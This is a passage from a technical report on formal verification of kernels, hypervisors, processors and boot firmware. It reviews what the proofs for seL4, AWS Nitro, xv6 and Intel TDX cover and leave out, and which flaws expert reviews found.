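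- **Virtual memory.** The kernel reaches its own data through translation tables that it also manages. Engineers identified the conditions under which this is safe and proved them, but the proof assistant could not check that they had identified them all.
- **DMA.** Either no device reads or writes memory directly, or every device that can do so behaves properly. Drivers for such devices need their own proofs.
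- **Side channels.** The model contains every route by which information can leak. The developers know this to be false. The confidentiality theorem, the only one that needs the assumption, covers stored data inside the kernel and leaves out timing.

The developers also assume that higher-order logic is consistent and that Isabelle/HOL checked the proof correctly, which they consider much safer assumptions.

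An evaluator should look next at the code that the proof leaves out. seL4's developers report no functional correctness defect in verified code in more than 15 years of testing and use. In the same period, they found small defects in every class of unverified code, including the boot code and the code that depends on hardware or compiler assumptions. The developers kept this record themselves, but they had little reason to invent the defects.

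The usual way to restrict DMA is with an IOMMU, but seL4's *Verified Configurations*, the project's list of what it has proved for which machines, says that no verified configuration takes the IOMMU into account.

### Which configurations have which proofs

seL4 is verified only for particular builds on particular boards. The fast path in the table is a separately optimised route for the most common messages between programs. It has only 287 lines of code, but proving that it behaves exactly like the normal route took one engineer about five months.

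| Configuration | Proofs listed by seL4 |
|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm, Sabre Lite board | Functional correctness with fast path, integrity, confidentiality, binary, system set-up |
| 32-bit Arm with floating-point support, IMX8MM board | Functional correctness with fast path |
| 32-bit Arm as a hypervisor, two boards | Functional correctness with fast path |
| 64-bit Arm as a hypervisor, Jetson TX2 board | Functional correctness with fast path; integrity in progress |
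| 64-bit RISC-V, HiFive board | Functional correctness, integrity, confidentiality; fast path in progress |
| 64-bit x86 | Functional correctness without fast path |
| Real-time versions for 32-bit Arm and RISC-V | Refinement down to the executable specification; C code in progress |

*The Next 700 Verified seL4 Platforms*, a talk by Klein (2025), lists 29 platforms on which seL4 runs. The documentation lists the full set of proofs for only one of them, the Sabre Lite, in a configuration without floating-point support or hypervisor mode. Anyone using seL4 as a hypervisor therefore has a proof of functional correctness but, so far, no completed security theorem. The project's Trustworthy Systems pages count the binary proof for 64-bit RISC-V as complete, but its list of configurations omits that proof. The multicore version is still unverified, and users have found defects in it.

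A product built on seL4 can end up outside the proofs. For *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints*, Iammongkol, Huang and Eyers (2026) built a gateway that decides whether to accept web requests. A tool generates about 4,000 lines of C from a 245-line specification and proves that the code accepts exactly the inputs the specification allows. The gateway runs on seL4, which is supposed to prevent requests from bypassing the check and unverified components from corrupting it.

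Iammongkol and colleagues state this isolation as a fact in their abstract. In a later table of assumptions, they write that the deployed version "is not the fully verified seL4 configuration" and contains unverified start-up code, device drivers and platform code. It also runs on x86, for which the seL4 project lists no integrity proof. One of the unverified drivers controls a network card, the kind of device that normally uses DMA. The theorem about the generated C is unaffected, since it does not depend on seL4, but the claim that nothing can bypass the code has much weaker support. The gap is easy to find because Iammongkol and colleagues disclosed it. If a vendor did not disclose such a gap, an evaluator would have to compare the exact build with the project's list.

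### The Nitro Isolation Engine

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, has applied the same methods to a commercial hypervisor. It announced the Nitro Isolation Engine in December 2025 and made it generally available in 2026 on servers with its Graviton5 processor. The engine is a small program that runs underneath the rest of AWS's hypervisor and keeps virtual machines apart from each other and from the hypervisor.

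Mulligan (2025), in *Nitro Isolation Engine*, explains that the engine isolates virtual machines mainly by controlling the tables that translate the addresses a virtual machine treats as physical memory into real physical addresses. A virtual machine cannot reach memory that is missing from its tables, and only the engine can change them. According to Saidi, in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, the engine also controls access to each machine's processor registers and devices, and the rest of the hypervisor has to go through a small set of calls. If that holds, a bug elsewhere in the hypervisor cannot expose a customer's data, so most of the hypervisor is no longer part of the TCB for secrecy.

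AWS wrote the engine in a restricted form of the programming language Rust and gave that language a precise meaning in Isabelle/HOL. The proofs cover three kinds of property:

- functional correctness, including memory safety, termination and the absence of runtime errors;
- confidentiality, a form of noninterference that exempts information a virtual machine is allowed to release;
- integrity, meaning that operations on one virtual machine leave the private state of another unchanged.

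Engineers verified the locks and other tools for coordinating processor cores separately, with two other systems, Iris and Verus.

Mulligan put the models and proofs at about 260,000 lines in December 2025. Chong, Dockins and colleagues reported in a conference abstract that the total had reached about 330,000 by 2026. According to the abstract, the proofs cover the main calls for managing virtual machines, power management, various utility calls, and part of the code that handles faults such as invalid memory accesses. They do not yet cover the virtual interrupt controller or the management of PCI devices, such as network cards and disk controllers. Mulligan had claimed functional correctness "for all operations" in the announcement, so the later, narrower account is the one to rely on.

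The proofs also assume that the hardware and the Rust compiler are correct. In the talk *Overview of the AWS Nitro System*, Wilson (2026) called the result comparable in rigour to seL4. The comparison is reasonable for the kinds of property proved, but seL4 on the Sabre Lite board also has a proof about its binary, and AWS has announced nothing similar. Saidi says that AWS plans to let third parties inspect the source code and proofs. Until they have done so, customers depend on AWS's description of the theorems.

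### A teaching kernel verified with AI agents

In September 2026, two researchers at MIT published a proof of xv6, a small Unix-like kernel used in teaching. The kernel's developers had not designed it for verification, and it does many things seL4's designers avoided. It runs on several cores at once, accepts interrupts while the kernel is working, and includes a file system and a driver for a disk that uses DMA.

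Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, prove what the bytes of the finished kernel do on a model of a complete RISC-V computer. The proof therefore does not depend on the C code or on the compiler, assembler and linker. The model combines the formal processor specification adopted by RISC-V International, the body that maintains the instruction set, with their own models of memory, devices and power failures. The proof also covers the boot code, the assembly code, the TLB, the translation tables and DMA from the disk, all of which seL4's proofs at least partly assume to be correct.

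Several cores make invariants harder to maintain. Suppose two cores each add 1 to a shared counter that stands at 5. Both may read 5 before either writes, and the counter ends at 6 when it should be 7. A lock prevents this by making one core wait. Kaashoek and Zeldovich reason about it with concurrent separation logic, in which a proof may use a memory location only while it owns it. The lock has this invariant:

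(lock = 0, and the invariant owns the counter) or (lock = 1).

To take the lock, a core swaps a 1 into it in one indivisible step. If the old value was 0, the core gains ownership of the counter. If it was 1, the core tries again. Only one core can own the counter at a time, so the proof can treat the addition as if no other core existed. The core must return ownership when it releases the lock.

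The main theorem describes what appears on the screen. If a user types `echo hello world`, the system can print only `hello world` or a permitted error from a list. This holds no matter how the cores interleave their work. Related guarantees cover files that must survive a power loss.

The kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly, which compile to 8,725 instructions. The proof has about 1.6 million lines, or roughly 240 per line of the kernel, compared with about 27 per line for the original seL4 proof. AI agents running in Anthropic's Claude Code helped write the proofs and intermediate specifications, while the two researchers supplied the overall plan and much of the design. Their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper. The proof assistant Rocq checks the proof, so nobody has to read it, but people do have to read the theorem and the model of the computer.

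The xv6 project took 102 days, including the time to build the framework. This is not directly comparable with seL4's 20 person-years, because seL4's team had to invent many of its methods. The xv6 project had two experts in charge and could build on existing tools and a ready-made processor model. Even so, the 2010 estimate that proving a new kernel correct would take six person-years now looks too high, at least for a kernel of this size.

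The project found 11 bugs in xv6, some of which could crash it. The project also found one bug in the official RISC-V specification and one in a tool that translates the specification for another proof assistant.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich note that their theorem limits what the system may print without requiring it to print anything, so a kernel that printed nothing would satisfy it. They ran xv6 in an emulator to confirm that it does respond. They also say they have not proved noninterference, so one program might still learn another's secrets. That gap alone would rule out xv6 for the rented server.

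The proof still depends on trusting Rocq's checker and the model. The model assumes that the kernel's bytes are already in memory at every start, so any firmware that loads them must be trusted too. It also assumes that other cores see one core's writes in the order it made them, so the theorem doesn't cover chips that reorder writes more freely. The remaining assumption about the processor is that its circuits carry out each instruction as specified, and establishing that requires a proof about the chip's design.

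## Proving a processor design correct

An instruction set architecture (ISA) is the documented behaviour of a processor that is visible to software. It defines what each instruction does to the registers and memory, as if the processor finished one instruction before starting the next. The caches, pipelines and predictors that implement the ISA are called the microarchitecture. They handle many instructions at once, sometimes out of order, but the outcome should be the same. The proofs about seL4 and xv6 assume this.

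Engineers write a chip's design as register-transfer level (RTL) code in a language such as SystemVerilog. The code lists the chip's registers, which store bits, and defines the value each one takes at the next clock tick. Tools then generate the circuits from this code. In *End-to-End Verification of ARM Processors with ISA-Formal*, Reid, Chen and colleagues (2016) report that, in their experience at the chip designer Arm, engineers introduce most errors when they translate the microarchitecture into RTL and optimise it. A proof about a more abstract description of the chip would miss many of these errors.

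### A lock that opens after four billion cycles

Suppose a chip has a lock bit that stops software from changing a security setting. Start-up code sets the lock, and it must then stay set until the next reset. By mistake, the design also clears it whenever a 32-bit cycle counter wraps round to zero. A reset sets every register to 0, and on each later cycle the chip does this:

```
if count = 2³² − 1 then lock := 0
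else if set then lock := 1
if set then was_set := 1
count := (count + 1) mod 2³²
```

The signal `set` comes from software. Verification engineers add bits like `was_set`, which are not part of the chip, so that they can state properties. The property *P* here is that if `was_set` is 1, then `lock` is 1.

Model checking is an automatic search of a model's states for a violation of a property. Bounded model checking limits the search to the first *k* cycles after a reset. Let each *s* stand for the values of all the registers at one moment, let Init describe the state after a reset, and let *T*(*s*, *s*′) mean that the circuit can go from *s* to *s*′ in one cycle. A tool makes *k* copies of the circuit and asks a solver for values that satisfy

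Init(*s*₀) ∧ *T*(*s*₀, *s*₁) ∧ … ∧ *T*(*s*ₖ₋₁, *s*ₖ) ∧ (¬*P*(*s*₀) ∨ … ∨ ¬*P*(*s*ₖ)),

where ∧, ∨ and ¬ mean "and", "or" and "not". Any solution is a real run from reset to failure, which an engineer can replay. If there is no solution, no run fails within *k* cycles.

With *k* = 100, the lock passes because the counter gets no further than 100. The first failure comes after 2³² cycles, about 4.3 billion. Simulating the full chip is too slow to find it. *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine* (Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues, 2009) reports that full-chip simulation of Intel's Core i7 ran at two to three cycles a second. At three cycles a second, a simulation would take about 45 years to reach the failure. The finished processor, at its launch speed of 2.66 billion cycles a second, would reach it in less than two seconds.

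Induction needs only one copy of the circuit. The engineer checks that *P* holds after a reset, and then asks the solver for a step that breaks it:

*P*(*s*) ∧ *T*(*s*, *s*′) ∧ ¬*P*(*s*′).

The state *s* can now be any combination of register values, however long the chip would take to reach it. The solver immediately returns one with `count` = 2³² − 1 and both `lock` and `was_set` equal to 1. One cycle later the lock is open. The engineer still has to decide whether the chip can reach this state. It can, because the counter passes through every value, so the bug is real.

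Now suppose the designers change the last line so that the counter stops at 1,000:

```
if count < 1000 then count := count + 1
```

The line that clears the lock is still there, but it can never take effect, so the design is safe. The induction step still fails as before, because the formula doesn't exclude a state with `count` = 2³² − 1. The engineer has to supply the invariant `count` ≤ 1000, which holds after a reset and is preserved by every step. With the invariant added to *P*, the solver finds no bad step, and the property holds for runs of any length.

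If the model is accurate, every counterexample from bounded model checking is genuine, but checking the first *k* cycles does not rule out a failure in cycle *k* + 1. Induction covers all cycles, but it produces false alarms until someone finds the right invariants. Finding them is hard on a real processor, and Kaivola and colleagues, who had years of practice, called the skill "something of a black art".

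### The Pentium division bug

A broken invariant also explains the most expensive arithmetic error in the history of processors. Intel's Pentium, released in 1993, divided by a form of long division. At each step it chose a quotient digit *q* from −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, subtracted *q* times the divisor *d* from the partial remainder *p*, and multiplied the result by 4 for the next step:

*p*′ = 4(*p* − *qd*).

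The method works as long as *p*/*d* stays between −8/3 and 8/3. If *q* is within 2/3 of *p*/*d*, then *p*′/*d* is within 4 × 2/3 = 8/3 of zero, so this bound also holds at the next step.

The circuit looked up *q* in a table of 2,048 entries, and five entries that should have contained 2 contained 0. If *p*/*d* is 2.5, for example, the correct digit, 2, gives a next value of 2. The digit 0 gives 10, which is far outside the range, and later digits cannot correct the error.

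Intel's own tests exposed the error in May 1994. Only about one in 9 billion values triggered it, so the company considered it trivial and quietly corrected later chips. Thomas Nicely, a number theorist, found it independently in October while working with prime numbers, and by December public anger had forced Intel to offer everyone a replacement, at a cost of $475 million. Intel blamed a script that had dropped five entries from the table. But *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), which reconstructs the table from the transistors on a faulty chip, finds 16 missing entries, 11 of which have no effect, and traces them to a mathematical mistake in the table's definition.

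An attempt to prove the invariant would have failed at the five harmful entries, no matter how rarely a division used them. After the affair, all major chip manufacturers adopted formal analysis of floating-point hardware, according to the *Report of the HPC Correctness Summit* (2017). At AMD, Moore, Lynch and Kaufmann proved the K5 processor's division routine correct with the theorem prover ACL2. Intel's first concerted effort, a one-off research project, covered all the floating-point circuits of the Pentium Pro. From the Pentium 4 onwards, Intel's product teams did this work themselves.

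### Proof instead of testing at Intel

Intel replaced most of the simulation of one large component of the Core i7, the execution cluster, with formal proof. The processor translates each instruction into one or more simpler microinstructions. There were more than 2,700 microinstructions, and the execution cluster carries out the computation for all of them.

Kaivola and colleagues used symbolic simulation, which runs the RTL with variables in place of some of its bits, so that the outputs are formulas. For each microinstruction, they proved that, under stated assumptions, the formula for the result equals the one in the specification. Some of the assumptions concerned the cluster's internal state, and proving these took an inductive invariant with about 800 parts. The invariant was this large because the design saves power by stopping the clock in idle circuits, and each stopped clock can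 leave old values behind.

Other assumptions concerned signals from the rest of the processor. The team turned each one into a check that ran during full-chip simulation, and found that some were wrong or too restrictive. Testing whether a proof's assumptions fit the surrounding hardware in this way takes little effort, and an evaluator can reasonably ask whether a vendor has done it.

The work took about 20 person-years, with a team perhaps slightly larger than a testing team would have been. Three bugs got past it into the first silicon, fewer than for any other cluster, and Intel fixed them before the design reached production quality:

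- The specification of one operation was incomplete. It treated a condition as irrelevant when it mattered.
- Two threads could overwrite each other's record of whether they were in 64-bit mode. The team had not yet verified that piece of logic.
- The cluster reported the wrong kind of memory fault in a rare case. It followed its protocol with the memory system correctly, but the protocol itself was wrong.

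Full-chip tests caught two more bugs. In one case, the RTL and the formal specification both reused material from an earlier project and neither included an intended change, so the design matched an outdated specification. Kaivola and colleagues attribute three of the five misses to incorrect specifications and two to unfinished work. In the parts they had finished and specified correctly, they found no missed bugs that their method should have caught.

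### Checking whole instructions

The execution cluster computes results, but other parts of the processor decide which instruction runs when and where its inputs come from. Arm's method, ISA-Formal, targets those decisions. Starting with an empty pipeline, a bounded model checker explores sequences of instructions and tests whether the last one in the sequence does what the ISA requires:

abs(state after) = ISA(abs(state before), instruction).

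The function abs extracts from the RTL the register values that software should see at that point. The main work for each new processor is writing abs, which is typically around 2,500 lines of code.

In one unreleased design that could start two instructions at a time, an instruction sometimes read its input from the wrong place. This happened only after a conditional instruction whose condition was false, and only with particular instructions in particular positions. The shortest sequence that triggered the error was five instructions long, and the model checker found it in two minutes. Another bug let the processor merge two instructions when it should not have. Arm had tests that confirmed merging happened when it should, but testing is poorly suited to showing that it never happens otherwise.

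Reid and colleagues applied the method to eight processors and found bugs in all of them that would have been hard to find by simulation. They state that the results are bounded, and that a guarantee for sequences of any length would need invariants. They chose automation partly because it is hard to hire enough experts to write proofs by hand. They left floating-point units and the memory system to other methods. Instruction fetch, memory management and exception handling would need further work before anyone could call a core fully verified. Slides by Arm (2017) list the Cortex-A53 and about ten others under "Arm CPUs verified with ISA-Formal", where "verified" therefore means that engineers searched for errors up to some depth.

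Centaur, a small maker of x86 processors, removed the bound but considered one instruction at a time. In *Verifying x86 Instruction Implementations*, Goel, Slobodova and colleagues (2019) split the proof into three theorems: the decoder interprets an instruction's bytes correctly, the resulting sequence of micro-operations has the effect that the ISA specifies, and the circuits carry out each micro-operation correctly. They used ACL2 to combine these into a theorem about the whole instruction. Among other bugs, they found a vector instruction that ignored the register that selects which elements to process, and instructions that failed to raise required exceptions.

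The Centaur theorems do not cover memory access or scheduling, and they assume that no other instruction interferes, which is what ISA-Formal checks. When the paper appeared, the team had completed only a small subset of about 3,400 instruction variants. Goel and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet completely verified an industrial processor, and there is little sign that this has changed. *ReFuzz* (2025), a paper on processor testing, describes formal verification as a technique mainly for units and subsystems, and testing as the more common way to check a whole processor against its ISA.

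Researchers have gone further with smaller designs. *Granite* (Lau, Erbsen and Chlipala, 2026) gives a machine-checked proof that the RTL of a pipelined processor with branch prediction, exceptions and interrupts implements its ISA and keeps to a stated limit on what its timing can reveal. The processor runs a minimal selection of RISC-V instructions in a single thread, from read-only program memory. The verification company Axiomise reports in *Formal verification of low-power RISC-V processors* that its exhaustive checks found bugs in cores that had already been verified and sent to manufacture. Axiomise is describing its own product, but its report fits Arm's experience with designs that had already been heavily tested.

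### Where the ISA model comes from

All these results compare a design with a formal model of the ISA, and proofs about software also rely on such models. For a long time, researchers wrote these models by hand from the manufacturer's manual. Fox and Myreen wrote one this way and tested it extensively against real chips. The ARMv7 isolation proof that treats "UNKNOWN" results as fixed values uses their model.

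Testing could not settle what the model should do where the manual is vague. Besides UNKNOWN results, the manual labels the behaviour of some instructions "UNPREDICTABLE" under certain conditions, which leaves each chip designer free to choose what happens. The model treats these cases much like errors and specifies no behaviour after them, so the theorem does not cover what happens when a malicious program runs such an instruction on a real chip. The manual forbids UNPREDICTABLE behaviour from doing anything that the program could not have done by other means, but Murray and van Oorschot find it somewhat ambiguous on whether this rules out leaks. As with UNKNOWN results, they think the isolation proof remains useful. That is reasonable if the chip's designers followed the manual, which a proof about the RTL would have to establish.

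Murray and van Oorschot suggest that letting the model choose any outcome in these cases might have been more accurate. This would help with integrity, but it would create the same problem for secrecy that refinement has with free choices, because an UNKNOWN result that may be any value may also be another program's secret. The model would also need a rule that the choice cannot depend on anything the program has no right to read.

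Arm has since produced models from the same source files as its manuals. *Trustworthy Specifications of ARM v8-A and v8-M System Level Architecture* (Reid, 2016) describes the five-year project that made this possible. At first the specification did not parse, and later versions could not execute any instructions. According to slides by Arm (2017), the company then tested it with 11,000 programs for its main architecture, totalling more than 2 billion instructions. RISC-V International also maintains an official model, which is 16,000 lines long according to *Lightweight Hypervisor Verification* (Castes, Costa and colleagues, 2025).

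Official models still contain mistakes, as the xv6 project found with the RISC-V model. *Verifying against the official ARM specification* reports that comparing processors with the specification has exposed errors in both. Such comparisons can't reveal an error that the specification and the chip share. *Formal validation of the Arm v8-M specification* points out that a specification describing what each instruction does is a poor way to state what must never happen, so an extension could break a basic security property without anyone noticing. To address this, Arm took general statements about security and exceptions from the manual's English text, wrote them in logic, and checked the detailed specification against them.

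### What a proof about the RTL leaves out

Even a complete proof that a core's RTL matches a correct ISA model would cover only part of the chip.

- **Microcode.** Kaivola and colleagues compare its complexity to that of a whole cluster. Intel's proof covered each microinstruction but not the programs built from them, while Centaur's method includes the microcode stored permanently on the chip. A later update invalidates the result for any instruction it changes, and the check on the update's signature joins the TCB.
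- **Debug and power logic.** Debug circuits let an outside tool stop the processor and read its registers, so a proof has to model them or assume that they are off. Power logic switches parts of the chip off and must restore their state correctly afterwards.
- **Interconnect.** Cores share the chip with memory controllers, an interrupt controller, IOMMUs and devices. When Baumann, Schwarz and Dam (2017), in *Compositional Verification of Security Properties for Embedded Execution Platforms*, set out to verify a hypervisor on an eight-core Arm chip, they had a detailed model of the processor but none of the other components. They described these abstractly, which leaves someone to show that the real components fit the descriptions.
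- **Synthesis.** The tools that turn RTL into circuits can introduce errors, much as a compiler can. Intel uses equivalence checking, which compares the RTL with the circuit diagrams by formal methods.
- **Manufacture.** Some electrical effects are impossible to model accurately in advance, so Intel still tests the finished silicon. Defects, and circuits that someone has maliciously added at the factory, are beyond the reach of any proof about the source code.

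### Bugs in processors on sale

Intel and AMD have together published more than 2,600 errata, or known errors in their processors, according to *ISAAC* (2025), a paper on speeding up processor tests. Many are obscure, such as one in Intel's 12th-generation Core processors that may cause a few instructions to save a floating-point pointer incorrectly in old compatibility modes. But an error in the instructions or registers that any program can use may undo all the isolation that a verified kernel provides.

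Researchers at the CISPA security institute in Germany disclosed a flaw of this kind, GhostWrite, in 2024. On the XuanTie C910, a RISC-V processor from Alibaba's subsidiary T-Head, certain vector instructions write straight to physical memory and bypass the address translation that keeps programs apart. An ordinary program can therefore change any memory on the machine, and it can also read any memory by altering the translation tables. The owner's only remedy is to switch off the vector instructions altogether.

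Formal checking could have caught this fault. A single instruction can trigger it, so even a shallow bounded check would reach it. The engineers would have needed a formal specification that included the vector instructions, and a property requiring every store by an ordinary program to go through address translation.

ÆPIC Leak would have been much harder to catch. Borrello and colleagues showed in 2022 that on several generations of Intel processors, reading certain addresses in the interrupt controller's register range returned leftover data from a buffer between two levels of cache. The attack requires administrator rights, but the leaked data could come from an SGX enclave, a TEE meant to protect its data even from administrators.

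Intel's manual leaves the result of such reads undefined, so a check for functional correctness would normally accept any value, including an enclave's secrets. A check for noninterference would detect the leak, because the value depends on data the reader is not allowed to see, but only if the model included the buffer and its path to the interrupt controller. The checks at Intel, Arm and Centaur all excluded the memory system or replaced it with a description of its interface, so none of them, as published, would have found the leak.

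## Verifying firmware and the boot chain

The proofs about seL4 and xv6 begin with the kernel already in memory. Firmware loads the kernel, so an attacker who controls the firmware can load an altered one that the proofs don't cover.

### Secure boot, measured boot and attestation

A machine's first instructions usually come from a boot ROM, a small memory inside the chip whose contents nobody can change after manufacture. In secure boot, this code checks a digital signature on the next program before running it. That program checks the one after it, and so on up to the operating system. A typical step looks like this:

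1. Copy the next program from storage into protected memory.
2. Check that the public key supplied with it belongs to the manufacturer, by comparing the key's hash (a short fingerprint of the data) with a value stored permanently in the chip.
3. Compute the program's hash and use the key to check that the manufacturer signed it.
4. Run the copy if the checks pass, and stop if they fail.

The boot code must copy the program out of storage before checking it. If it checked the program in storage and then read it again to run it, an attacker who controlled the storage could supply the genuine program for the check and a different one for the run. This is a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. *PA-Boot* (2022), which describes a verified boot protocol for multiprocessor machines, cites earlier projects that used model checking to rule out such flaws in firmware loaders.

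Measured boot keeps a record of what ran, whether or not anyone signed it. Before each program starts, the one before it computes its hash and mixes that into a register *r*, which software cannot set directly:

*r* ← *H*(*r* ‖ *H*(next program)).

Here *H* is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings of bits. The final value of *r* depends on every program and their order. An attacker who replaces the second program in the chain cannot hide the change, because the replacement's hash is already in *r* by the time it runs, and it can only mix further values into *r*. For attestation, the hardware signs *r* with a fresh random number from the verifier, so nobody can replay an old report. Both methods rely on trusting the first program in the chain.

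### How TDX starts

The boot chain on a rented server normally ends in the host's hypervisor. A confidential virtual machine removes that hypervisor from the customer's TCB, and Intel supports such machines with Trust Domain Extensions (TDX). The memory controller encrypts each confidential machine's memory with a separate key, and the hardware blocks DMA to that memory regardless of how the host configures the IOMMU. The host still allocates memory and processor time, but it has to call the TDX Module, firmware that runs in its own processor mode, to create, run or destroy a confidential machine. Intel doesn't promise availability because the host can always withhold resources.

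The boot firmware is also outside the TCB that Intel claims for TDX, so TDX needs a second chain of trust that starts after the ordinary one. Aktas, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) Security Review*, a review by Google with Intel's cooperation, describe its steps:

1. A program called MCHECK, delivered inside the processor's microcode update, checks that the boot firmware has set up memory safely. Two addresses must not refer to the same memory cell, for example.
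2. The operating system asks the processor to run a small signed loader. The processor checks the signature and runs the loader from its cache while the other cores wait.
3. That loader installs another loader in a reserved region of memory, which stays there.
4. The resident loader copies the TDX Module into the reserved region, and then checks Intel's key, the signature and the Module's hash.

Aktas and colleagues confirmed that the copying in the last step comes before the checks.

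A signature stays valid after someone finds a bug in the signed code, so an attacker could load an old, flawed version of the first loader. Intel has the processor refuse to run an older loader after a newer one, rather than keeping a permanent list of banned versions. Nobody can raise the version number the processor has recorded. The number in an attestation report is therefore the lowest that has run since the machine started, and a customer can reject the machine if that number is too low.

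Two parts of the chain are hard to assess from outside. Intel encrypts MCHECK and does not publish its source, so Aktas and colleagues had to rely on Intel's description of most of its checks. They also realised that the first loader shares its privileged mode with several other signed Intel modules that do unrelated jobs, such as configuring the boot process. A flaw in any of these modules could compromise TDX, so they belong in its TCB too.

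### Why firmware is hard to verify

Firmware interacts with hardware constantly, whereas a kernel does so in only a few places. It reads device registers, uses instructions that exist on only one family of processors, and relies on data that earlier boot stages left at fixed addresses. None of this appears in the C source code, so anyone proving something about the code must first model its surroundings.

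Amazon's cloud division has proved that the first boot code to run in its data centres is memory safe, meaning that it never reads or writes outside the memory it should be using. *Model Checking Boot Code from AWS Data Centers* (Cook, Khazem and colleagues, 2018) describes the proof, which used the bounded model checker CBMC. The team had to extend CBMC to handle device registers that appear as memory addresses, and to read the linker's instructions, which determine where code and data go in memory. Memory safety rules out a large class of attacks on boot code, but it does not establish that the code checks signatures correctly.

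The TDX Module has the same difficulties on a larger scale. Beyer, Chien and colleagues (2026), in *A Case Study in Firmware Verification*, applied six automatic verification tools to its production source code. They modelled the hardware in three ways:

- For standard processor instructions, they wrote equivalent C code.
- For instructions specific to TDX, they let the result be any value at all, and made the model more precise only if this caused a false alarm.
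- For memory that earlier boot stages had filled, they used ordinary variables as stand-ins.

Letting an instruction's result take any value is safe with respect to that result, because a property that holds for every possible value also holds for the one the real processor returns. This approach requires little knowledge of the hardware, and most of these rough models turned out to be precise enough. But the models let an instruction change only its result and the data passed to it for modification, so the proof would not account for anything else a real instruction altered.

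The firmware's programming style caused more trouble than the hardware. Hardware registers are scarce, so firmware reuses the same bits for different purposes. A 32-bit value may be a single code in one operation and six small fields in another, and C programmers express this by declaring several layouts for the same memory. Several tools could not read nested versions of these declarations. Firmware also specifies the exact spacing of data in memory, which CBMC and two other tools handled incorrectly. Huang (2026), the Intel member of the team, writes in the post *From Benchmarks to Proofs* that such misreadings can make a tool give a wrong answer without an error message.

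### What the formal study checked

The Module offers 77 functions to the host and 31 to the protected virtual machines. A malicious host or virtual machine can call any function available to it with any input. Beyer and colleagues chose 22 of the 108 functions, including every one that moves the Module or a virtual machine from one life-cycle stage to another. For each chosen function in version 1.5.05, they wrote a proof harness, a short program that sets up the conditions of a test.

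One function, for example, sets the encryption key for a protected virtual machine. The host identifies the machine by the address of a page in memory, and certain bits of the address must be zero. The harness for an invalid address does this:

```
give the module's state and the inputs arbitrary values
assume the address is invalid
assume everything else is valid
call the function
assert that it returned the error "invalid address"
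```

The tool then searches for a state and input that satisfy the assumptions but violate the assertion. If none exists, the function rejects every invalid address, whereas a tester could try only a few. Most of the harnesses, like this one, check how functions handle bad inputs or wrong states, because ordinary testing covers these cases poorly. Others check that a function leaves certain registers unchanged, or that execution can reach a particular point. Checking reachability exposes harnesses with contradictory assumptions, under which any assertion would hold.

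The harnesses produced 418 tasks, and each tool had an hour of processor time per task. At least one tool solved 245 of them, or 59 percent. KLEE, which runs a program on symbols instead of numbers, solved 237, and CBMC solved 117. Three of the six tools solved none. The tools solved all 13 tasks for one function but only 5 of 25 for another, which takes memory pages back from protected machines. The 59 percent includes tasks that only test whether a tool can reach a point in the code, so it is not the share of security properties proved.

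In slides for their conference talk, Beyer and colleagues report nine issues in the Module and its specification, all since fixed, and another nine in the verification tools. The slides give no severity ratings. The work took 10 to 12 person-months and had financial support from Intel. It is a modest cost beside the 20 person-years of the seL4 proof, but the results are also much weaker. Beyer and colleagues checked each function by itself and left out:

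- noninterference and other properties about the flow of information;
- interactions between several virtual machines or several calls;
- the integrity of complex data structures, which no available tool could handle.

So the study did not test the main promise of TDX, that the host learns nothing about a protected machine's data.

Other researchers have proved secrecy properties for models of TDX, including its attestation protocol. Beyer and colleagues point out that the implementation can still have bugs even if the design is sound. Code-level verification has gone further for Arm's equivalent of the TDX Module. One team verified an early prototype in the proof assistant Rocq, and others used CBMC and a similar tool to check the reference version against conditions generated from a machine-readable specification. For TDX, Beyer and colleagues had to interpret Intel's specification where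 it left gaps.

Huang describes a parallel project by Intel and Princeton University that verified sequences of calls. The researchers first proved a summary of each function, stating what must be true before the call and what is true after it. They then replaced each function's code with its summary and checked that each call in a sequence leaves the system in the state the next one needs. All eight sequences they tried, covering 25 functions, passed. Without the summaries, none of the checks finished within the two-hour limit.

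### What the expert reviews found

Experts have also searched TDX for flaws by hand. The table includes the two Google reviews and a joint review by Microsoft and Intel, published in August 2024. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent review. The reviews and the formal study looked at different versions and parts of the code, so their totals can't be used to judge which method works better.

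| Work | Version and scope | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| Aktas and colleagues (Google, 2023) | Version 1.0 before release: the Module and both loaders, over nine months | 10 confirmed vulnerabilities, 5 extra defensive changes |
| Microsoft and Intel (2024) | Version 1.5, including live migration | Several vulnerabilities |
| Beyer and colleagues (2026) | Version 1.5.05: 22 of the Module's 108 functions, one at a time | 9 issues in the Module and its specification |
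| Swidowski and colleagues (Google, 2026) | Version 1.5 as on sale in mid-2025: mainly live migration and nested virtual machines | 5 vulnerabilities, 35 lesser findings |

The most serious flaw from 2023 was in the first loader. When it finished, it restored the host's table of interrupt handlers, which lists where the processor should jump if an error occurs. It then restored some other settings before giving up its special privileges. A malicious host could supply an invalid address as one of those settings. Restoring it caused an error, and the processor jumped to a handler the host had chosen, still with the loader's full privileges. Intel fixed this before release by restoring the table later and checking a return address that could cause the same problem.

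This flaw depended on the order of a few assembly instructions, which tools that analyze only C would not have checked. Aktas and colleagues demonstrated it in a simulator because they had no TDX hardware. *Formal Verification of Secure Encrypted Virtualization* (2026), a survey of work on TEEs, notes that their review provided no formal guarantee.

Version 1.5 added 34,862 lines of code, largely so that a protected virtual machine could contain other virtual machines and move to another server while running. For the second Google review, Swidowski and colleagues could run attacks on a TDX machine, and they used Google's Gemini model to help find bugs. Conventional static analysis tools contributed little. Four of the five vulnerabilities let an attacker read some of the Module's memory, three of them through speculative execution. The fifth gives a malicious host complete control of a protected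 virtual machine. Valamehr (2026), in *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies*, counts another 35 weaknesses, bugs and suggestions for improvement. The review did not cover attacks that observe a virtual machine's pattern of memory access.

### A setting changed after the check

A time-of-check to time-of-use flaw in live migration gives the host control. A protected machine can have a debug setting that lets the host read its memory. Customers can see this setting in the attestation report and should refuse to put secrets in a machine that has it on. A machine that can migrate must never have debugging on.

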